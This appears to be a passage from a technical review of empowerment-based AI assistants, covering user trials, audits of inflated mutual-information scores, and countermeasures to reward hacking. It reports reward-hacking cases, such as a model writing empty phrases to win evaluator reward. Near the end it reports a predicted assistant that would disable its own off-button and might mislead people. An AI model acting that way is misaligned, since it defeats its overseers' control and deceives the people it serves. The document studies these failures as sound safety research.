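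A correlation of 0.87 over all the interfaces is also weak evidence about the very best scores, because it mostly reflects the difference between bad angles and good ones. A stronger optimizer would mostly compare candidates that all score well.

### LIMIT and learning by gradient descent

A later trial, *LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023), used a more powerful kind of optimizer but did not measure empowerment. It studied interfaces that guide a person with signals. The interface has information hidden from the person, such as where her phone is, and has to learn which lights, sounds or pressures help her find it. The target is I(a; θ | s), the mutual information between her action a and the hidden information θ in state s. It measures how strongly that information affects her actions, so the influence runs from the machine to the person.

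Three neural networks provide a proxy for mutual information. One chooses the signal, one predicts how the person will respond, and a decoder tries to recover the hidden information from the predicted responses. Gradient descent trains all three together to reduce the sum of the prediction and decoding errors, which is not a bound on mutual information. Because the decoder receives only predicted behaviour, the interface could in principle learn signals that the simulated person distinguishes but the real person does not. The prediction error counteracts this by comparing the model with the person's recorded actions.

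Eleven people used LIMIT, which had been pretrained with simulated partners, and a rival interface that had access to the task reward and used Bayesian optimization to raise it. The interfaces signaled with lights, sounds or haptic pressure. With lights, people ended closer to the hidden position with LIMIT than with the rival. With sounds and haptic pressure, they were about as accurate with either interface but took less time and moved less with LIMIT. The statistical tests treat repeated attempts by the same person as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest. In a separate online test, 37 people guessed hidden positions more accurately with a pretrained LIMIT interface than with a random one.

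LIMIT performed comparably to a system that could see the true reward, but this result reflects learning speed as much as the quality of LIMIT's proxy. Each person had only five or ten attempts per task, which were too few for the other system to explore many signals and left little time for gradient descent to exploit errors in LIMIT's proxy.

Christie and Losey describe two ways an interface could score highly without helping the user. In the first, she misreads a signal. A blue light might mean that the phone is on the right, while she takes it to mean left. Her actions then depend perfectly on the phone's location but lead her away from it. They rely on her to notice the mistake and change her interpretation, which she can do because the interface reveals the answer after each attempt. The second failure could occur even if she understood every signal. A driver going straight ahead should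 often ignore a pedestrian on the far pavement, but the objective favours signals that make her speed up or slow down in response.

### Empower and predictable code

Empower, the method in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and then stop. It relies on the fact that mutual information cannot exceed entropy:

I(next text; future | text so far) ≤ H(next text | text so far).

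A language model estimates the right-hand side as −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gives to the text the writer produced. An estimate from one sample is noisy. If a writer uses one word 90% of the time and another 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits for the first word and 3.32 bits for the second. The average estimate is at least as large as the entropy, however poorly the model predicts.

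The bound is informative only when it is low. Unpredictable text may matter a lot or not at all. For example, a random comment in a program is hard to predict but changes nothing when the program runs. Empower avoids this problem by selecting only predictable passages.

Passages below a threshold are selected once, before training, and the assistant then learns to reproduce them. During training, it never receives the likelihood as a reward, tries new suggestions to see how they score, or changes what the person does next. Errors in the estimate can put the cut in the wrong place, but the assistant can't search for those errors because it doesn't act during training.

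In the experiments in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, a language model wrote the programs, which were correct and incorrect attempts at 4,138 competition problems. The paper presents Empower as needing only examples of human writing.

#### What 18 programmers preferred

Eighteen people tried to solve a Python problem, first alone for up to 25 minutes and then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

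Fourteen of the 18, or 78%, said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015). That p-value is one-sided, and a two-sided test gives 0.031. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The other measurements describe how people used the suggestions:

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
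| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower, but Empower also made fewer suggestions. The figures imply that a typical participant accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and about 21 from the untrained model. People deleted fewer characters with Empower partly because its suggestions were shorter. They deleted about 22% of the average suggestion's length with Empower and 16% with the untrained model, assuming that accepted suggestions were of typical length.

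These results fit the idea that people like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner, but they do not show that the programmers had more control. The paper does not report how many participants solved the problem with each assistant or how quickly, and it does not estimate their empowerment. Preference is a poor substitute for measuring performance or empowerment. In real conversations with AI assistants, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them.

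The study's threshold of 4 bits was also loose, since it admits any continuation with a probability above one in 16. Three even choices between two options use only 3 bits, so a training passage could include several decisions that a programmer might want to make herself.

The evidence on task success comes from tests with simulated programmers, which used a stricter threshold of 0.32 bits, or a probability of about 80%. On 554 problems, a simulated programmer based on the Gemma model solved 17.6% with the Empower-trained Llama assistant and 7.0% with the best alternative. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. In each case, the model that played the programmer had also written the assistant's training examples, so the assistant had been trained to predict the same programmer it would help, and real programmers would be less familiar to it.

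### How hard the assistants searched

The trials show that people can benefit from assistants and interfaces built on these scores, but none of them trained a flexible policy for a long time on a learned estimate alone. AvE used a powerful learning algorithm, but its score was a fixed formula with a small weight compared with the reward for landing. MIMI optimized a learned estimate alone, but it had only a handful of parameters and calculated its bound on held-out data. LIMIT trained neural networks for only a few short sessions, and Empower did not optimize its score online. None of the trials used the ESR reward most exposed to inflation, which is a difference between raw critic scores.

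The trials also involved one user at a time, so they could not reveal the kind of harm to bystanders that Yang and colleagues found in simulations.

The optimization in these trials was gentle partly for practical reasons. MIMI tested at most 30 interfaces in about half an hour, or one a minute, and at that pace an eight-hour day would allow only 480. Training a large neural network usually takes far more experience than one volunteer can provide. A company with a million users could collect a million minutes of interaction at once, so a commercial assistant could search much harder than any of the systems in these trials.

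## Checks and countermeasures, and the evidence for each

The harder an assistant searches for a high empowerment score, the less reliably the score measures the person's empowerment. A developer can check the score after training against measurements that the assistant had no chance to exploit, or change the reward so that there is less to exploit. Most of the evidence on countermeasures comes from other learned rewards, mainly the reward models that developers use to train chatbots.

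### Checking a trained assistant

The simplest check compares the training score with the entropy of the person's actions, which the score's true average cannot exceed. If the person chooses among four buttons, this limit is at most ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Nobody knows a real person's entropy exactly, but it can be replaced with the cross-entropy of a model that predicts her actions on new data, as in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. The limit still holds if the model predicts poorly, though it is looser.

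The limit applies only to the average reward per step. If a person uses a button one time in ten and it works, the correct reward for that press is ln 10 = 2.30 nats. An average below the limit can still be far too high.

A fresh critic can detect errors below the limit. The developer freezes the assistant, records new episodes with it, trains a new critic on half of them and calculates the normalized InfoNCE bound on the other half. The candidates must come from the same situation as the true partner, because otherwise the bound also counts information from the situation itself. Overfitting, old records and the conditioning residual cannot push this value above the truth on average. Evidence from language models suggests that comparing the original critic's estimate with the new one can be informative. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that training against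 one reward model could fail to improve the score from another trained on the same data.

A low value from a fresh critic may mean that the person has little control or that the critic has learned too little. The critic also must not receive the assistant's action as input, or it will count buttons that the assistant rewires at random as giving the person full control.

Repeating the estimate with different numbers of candidates K shows whether the log K ceiling is holding it down. With a perfect critic and equally likely outcomes, the values in nats are:

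| Outcomes | True value | K = 64 (ceiling 4.16) | K = 256 (ceiling 5.55) | K = 1,024 (ceiling 6.93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.12 | 5.38 | 6.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 4.16 | 5.55 | 6.93 |

An estimate that keeps rising with K, the number of candidates, is saturated. An estimate that stays level is not necessarily accurate, because a critic that has learned nothing gives 0 for every K. Garg and colleagues found a related ceiling when they adapted a skill-discovery estimator to recorded robot data and the estimator returned log K almost everywhere. K is the number of skills in that method, so a developer would have to vary the number of skills instead of the number of candidates.

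None of these checks separates what a person's action causes from what it merely predicts, for instance because it reveals her goal. In a simulator, the developer can separate the two by repeatedly restoring the same saved state, replacing her action with a random one, letting the assistant respond as usual, and counting how often she ends up in each place. With 1,000 random presses of four buttons that lead to four rooms, chance patterns add less than 0.005 nats to the estimate. The result is only as good as the simulator, which must also model her later actions if the outcome is many steps ahead.

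Control that is worthless to the person passes all of these checks, so the developer also has to measure success on tasks that the person chose. This is slow, because distinguishing a success rate of 70% from one of 80% takes about 290 attempts with each assistant by the usual statistical standards. It also doesn't measure the effect on other people. To include them, Yang and colleagues suggest comparing a bystander's influence under the trained assistant with her influence under a reference assistant.

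### A worked audit

In this invented example, a person presses four buttons equally often, and each is supposed to take her to a different room. During training, the assistant's score rises from 1.0 to 1.9 nats. The developer then runs every check on both the trained assistant and one that does nothing.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | Idle assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 1.0 | 1.9 |
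| Entropy of her presses | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Fresh critic, K = 64 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Fresh critic, K = 256 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Fresh critic, K = 1,024 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Random presses, outcomes counted | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Chosen room reached | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

With four available actions, the maximum possible score is 1.39 nats, so at least 0.51 nats of the 1.9 score is error. That alone does not show whether the assistant helped, because her real control could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.39 nats. The fresh critic's estimate is 0.40 nats for every K, so the ceiling set by K is not what keeps it low. The estimate from counts is 0.45 nats, the value for buttons that work 70% of the time, so the fresh critic's estimate is only slightly too low.

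The column for the idle assistant shows the harm. Without help, the buttons worked 90% of the time and gave her 0.95 nats. Training nearly doubled the score while her real control fell by half, and she now reaches the room she wants less often.

If the fresh critic's estimate and the counts had both risen while her success at tasks fell, she would have gained control that was of no use to her. If the fresh critic's estimate alone had stayed low, the developer should suspect that the critic is wrong.

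Published work covers parts of this audit. The ESR paper reports task success with simulated people, and the EELMA paper compares its estimates with counts. The MIMI trial came closest to a full audit because it measured both the score on held-out data and how well real users performed.

### Rewarding the normalized bound

An assistant like ESR's could receive the normalized InfoNCE score as its reward instead of the difference between raw scores. This would cancel the conditioning residual and any constant that gives the assistant a reason to prolong an episode. The published ESR experiments do not include this variant. MIMI did select interfaces by a valid bound, and its users improved, but it searched over at most eight parameters.

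Candidates are hard to find because a person rarely faces exactly the same situation twice. A simulator can replay the situation. Without one, the developer can hold the later state fixed and compare the person's action with alternatives sampled from a model of her behaviour, but the guarantee then holds only if that model is right. Garg and colleagues tried a related estimator on recorded robot data. They trained a critic to distinguish recorded actions from actions generated by a model of the recorded behaviour, but this did not produce a usable map of empowerment. They could not collect fresh data to correct the model's errors, so the idea might work better during live training.

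### Combining several critics

A developer can also train several critics and reduce the reward where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine reward models: take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose three empowerment critics score a room with four working buttons 1.3, 1.4 and 1.4 nats, and a room with dead buttons 4.5, 0.1 and −0.1. The averages are 1.37 and 1.50, so an assistant that follows the average chooses the dead room. The lowest scores are 1.3 and −0.1, and subtracting a tenth of the variance from the averages gives 1.37 and 1.05, so an assistant that uses either of these methods chooses the working room.

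This could work well against the conditioning residual, because critics with different random starting weights may well end up with different residuals.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why averaging helps. If a learned reward is close to the true reward on the original model's answers, improvements in one carry over to the other, and averaging brings the learned reward closer. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the formula

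variance of the average error = σ² ( 1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J )

for J judges whose individual errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.60σ² and a hundred reduce it to 0.505σ², so adding judges soon achieves almost nothing.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Lowering an answer's true quality and raising every judge's overrating of it by the same amount would leave the scores unchanged. Detecting the error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

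There is a limit to how much a search can exploit the remaining error. If the average error has variance v and no unusually heavy tails, the best-scoring of N options is overrated by at most √(2v ln N) on average, apart from any constant offset. With a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, that limit is 0.74 nats for a thousand options and 1.05 for a million. The limit grows slowly with N, but 0.74 nats is already more than half the empowerment that four reliable buttons provide (ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats).

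In experiments with language models, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when their members were pretrained separately, but some errors remained because every member made them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model solved school mathematics problems and earned reward when an evaluator judged its answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty phrases, such as saying that this was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the judgements of four evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

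Accuracy remained stable when the evaluator saw the true answer in 10% of cases, and declined only slightly when it saw the answer in 1%. Counts of outcomes from a simulator might keep an empowerment critic accurate in the same way.

Penalizing disagreement has a cost of its own, because it discourages the exploration that Strouse and colleagues encouraged by rewarding disagreement.

### Staying near a trusted policy

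Another approach restricts which states the assistant can visit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that a flawed reward often works well for ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, high average speed goes with short journeys as long as cars drive as people do. Cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the main road fast but left the cars on the ramps standing still.

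Their remedy is to subtract a penalty when a policy visits situations that a trusted policy rarely visits. They measure the departure by the χ² divergence,

χ² = E[ μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1 ],

where μ and μ₀ are the shares of time that the new and the trusted policy spend in state s taking action a, and the average follows the new policy. If the new policy confines itself to situations that take up a third of the trusted policy's time, and otherwise divides its time in the same way, χ² is 2. If they take up a tenth, it is 9.

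Suppose the flawed and the true reward have correlation r under the trusted policy. With all gains in standard deviations, the theorem states

true gain ≥ (1/r) [ measured gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

For a correlation of 0.8 and a measured gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.19 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is −1.0, so the formula no longer guarantees an improvement.

The table shows the true reward in four of their five environments. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

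| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on unusual actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Penalty on unusual situations and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Restricting single actions was not enough in the glucose simulator, where giving slightly less insulin each time eventually took patients far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty also worked in the fifth environment, which involved training a chatbot. These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report them for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer would not know the true reward.

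Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) retested the method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and found that it undertrained the neural network that estimates the ratio μ/μ₀. Policies could therefore still enter situations that the trusted policy never visited, though more training reduced this problem. The paper's own method trains policies for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the flawed reward, and it achieved better worst-case results. In the chatbot environment, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the trusted policy.

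None of these environments involved empowerment, and there is no obvious policy for an empowerment assistant to trust. ESR starts from random behaviour, which is a poor model of good assistance. An idle assistant is safer, but any help requires actions that an idle assistant never takes, which makes the penalty infinite. An earlier assistant that had helped people in trials might be a better choice. The developer would also have to measure the correlation r without using the critic.

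### Why accuracy is not enough

Even a perfect estimator of mutual information would mislead an assistant if the outcomes were trivial. Suppose a person has a thousand buttons, each of which puts a cup in a slightly different place, all within a millimetre of one another. If the places are distinguishable, she has ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats of control. But if the value of the cup's position changes by at most 1 unit per metre, her best choice is at most 0.001 units better than her worst. An assistant with a perfect estimator would prefer these buttons to four that lead to different rooms. With a cruder estimator that could not distinguish the cup's positions, it would correctly prefer the four.

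Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that this gap has no limit. When states are continuous, any number of distinguishable skills can lead to results that are arbitrarily close together. Mutual information can then grow without bound while the benefit for any smoothly varying reward shrinks towards zero. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on ESR.

The paper gives a lower bound on the average benefit of choosing the best skill in a world with finitely many states. If rewards vary at random without favouring any state, this benefit is at least about half the mutual information in nats, on the paper's reward scale. The bound cannot be used to rank situations, because two clearly separate outcomes can carry more information than three overlapping ones that are more useful on average. If some states matter more than others, mutual information can be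 arbitrarily large while the benefit is almost zero.

### Measures that take distance into account

Ozair and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein dependency measure so that tiny differences would count for little. It is the cost of rearranging the probabilities of true action–outcome pairs until they match those of random pairs, where moving probability farther costs more. An equivalent formula uses a critic:

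I_W(A; S′) = max over f of { E_true[ f(A, S′) ] − E_random[ f(A, S′) ] }.

The critic f must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its scores for two action-outcome pairs can differ by no more than the distance between the pairs. A millimetre's difference in outcome therefore cannot produce a large difference in score. If two reliable buttons lead to different places, and the buttons count as at least as far apart as the places, the measure is half the distance between the places. It is 5 metres for places 10 metres apart and half a millimetre for places a millimetre apart, while mutual information is ln 2 in both cases. Unlike AvE's spread, the Wasserstein measure is zero when outcomes do not depend on the action.

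The original work concerned representations of images, and later researchers applied the idea to agents' skills. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) used a related objective in a gridworld and a continuous four-room world to make skills cover more distance. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes the reward in current use as

( φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ) )ᵀ z,

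where z is a direction assigned to the skill, and the encoding φ cannot change by more than the distance between the two states. The agent therefore earns more the farther it moves in its assigned direction.

The choice of distance is critical, as *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) emphasizes. Pixel differences between images may mean little, so in METRA, Park and colleagues use the minimum number of steps from one state to another. This would reduce the value of slightly different poses, but not of useless switches, since flipping each one takes a step. A person's own sense of which outcomes differ would be a better guide, but the assistant would have to learn it. Enforcing the Lipschitz limit is also difficult, and Ozair and colleagues warn that their approximation may not be effective for complex tasks. These papers tested representations and an agent's own skills, not assistance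 to a person.

Adding noise is a simpler way to make small differences count for less. Garg and colleagues note that without noise, the information reaches its maximum as soon as no two skills pass through the same state, however close their paths are. They added a little randomness to the agent's actions so that nearby futures would overlap. But varying the amount of noise a thousandfold hardly changed the final estimate, so something else in their model may determine how much the differences between nearby futures count.

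### Computing power from an explicit model

Heitzig and Potham replace mutual information with a measure of the goals a person can reach. The assistant needs a model of how the world works and of how people act when they have a particular goal, but it does not guess which goal they have. In Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²,

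where C(g) is the discounted probability that she reaches goal g, and the sum runs over all her possible goals. Squaring is their suggested way to favour reliable control.

If the four rooms are the only goals and delay does not matter, four reliable buttons give 2 bits, buttons that work 70% of the time give 0.97 bits, and buttons that lead to a random room give −2 bits. The measure also detects rewired controls. If there are two goals, the interface always delivers the one she did not choose, and she keeps pressing as before, her probability of reaching the goal she is pursuing is 0, whichever it is.

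A second formula combines the power of everyone affected. At its usual setting, no gain for one person can compensate for taking away another's last choice between two options, which would give bystanders some protection. The model also allows for human error, so the assistant limits the number of options if a larger menu makes mistakes more likely. In one example calculation, with a rationality parameter of 2, the limit is about six.

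Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version on an assistant in a small gridworld. In all five runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way so that a simulated person could pass. The experiment tested an empowerment assistant directly, but the robot learned in the same simulated world where it was tested, so there was little or no model error.

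Outside a gridworld, errors in the empowerment estimate come from the model rather than the critic. If the model represents a person as understanding every button, the assistant gets full credit even for buttons she cannot interpret. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", where training favours convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour.

As a hedge, their assistant chooses actions with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the estimated long-term power in bits after each action, rather than always choosing the one with the highest estimate. This protection is weak unless β is small. With β = 5, a useless action that the model overrates by 1 bit relative to a useful one is 32 times as likely to be chosen. With β = 1, it is only twice as likely, but the assistant also neglects useful actions more often.

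Their analysis predicts some unwelcome behaviour even with a correct model. The assistant would usually disable a button that destroys it, because losing the assistant would permanently reduce the person's power. It might also mislead people about one another if that helped them reach more goals.

Heitzig and Potham leave scalable estimation and tests with real people to later work. In a large world, the assistant would have to learn both the model and the probabilities C(g), and a policy trained to raise those probabilities could exploit errors in the model and in the estimates.
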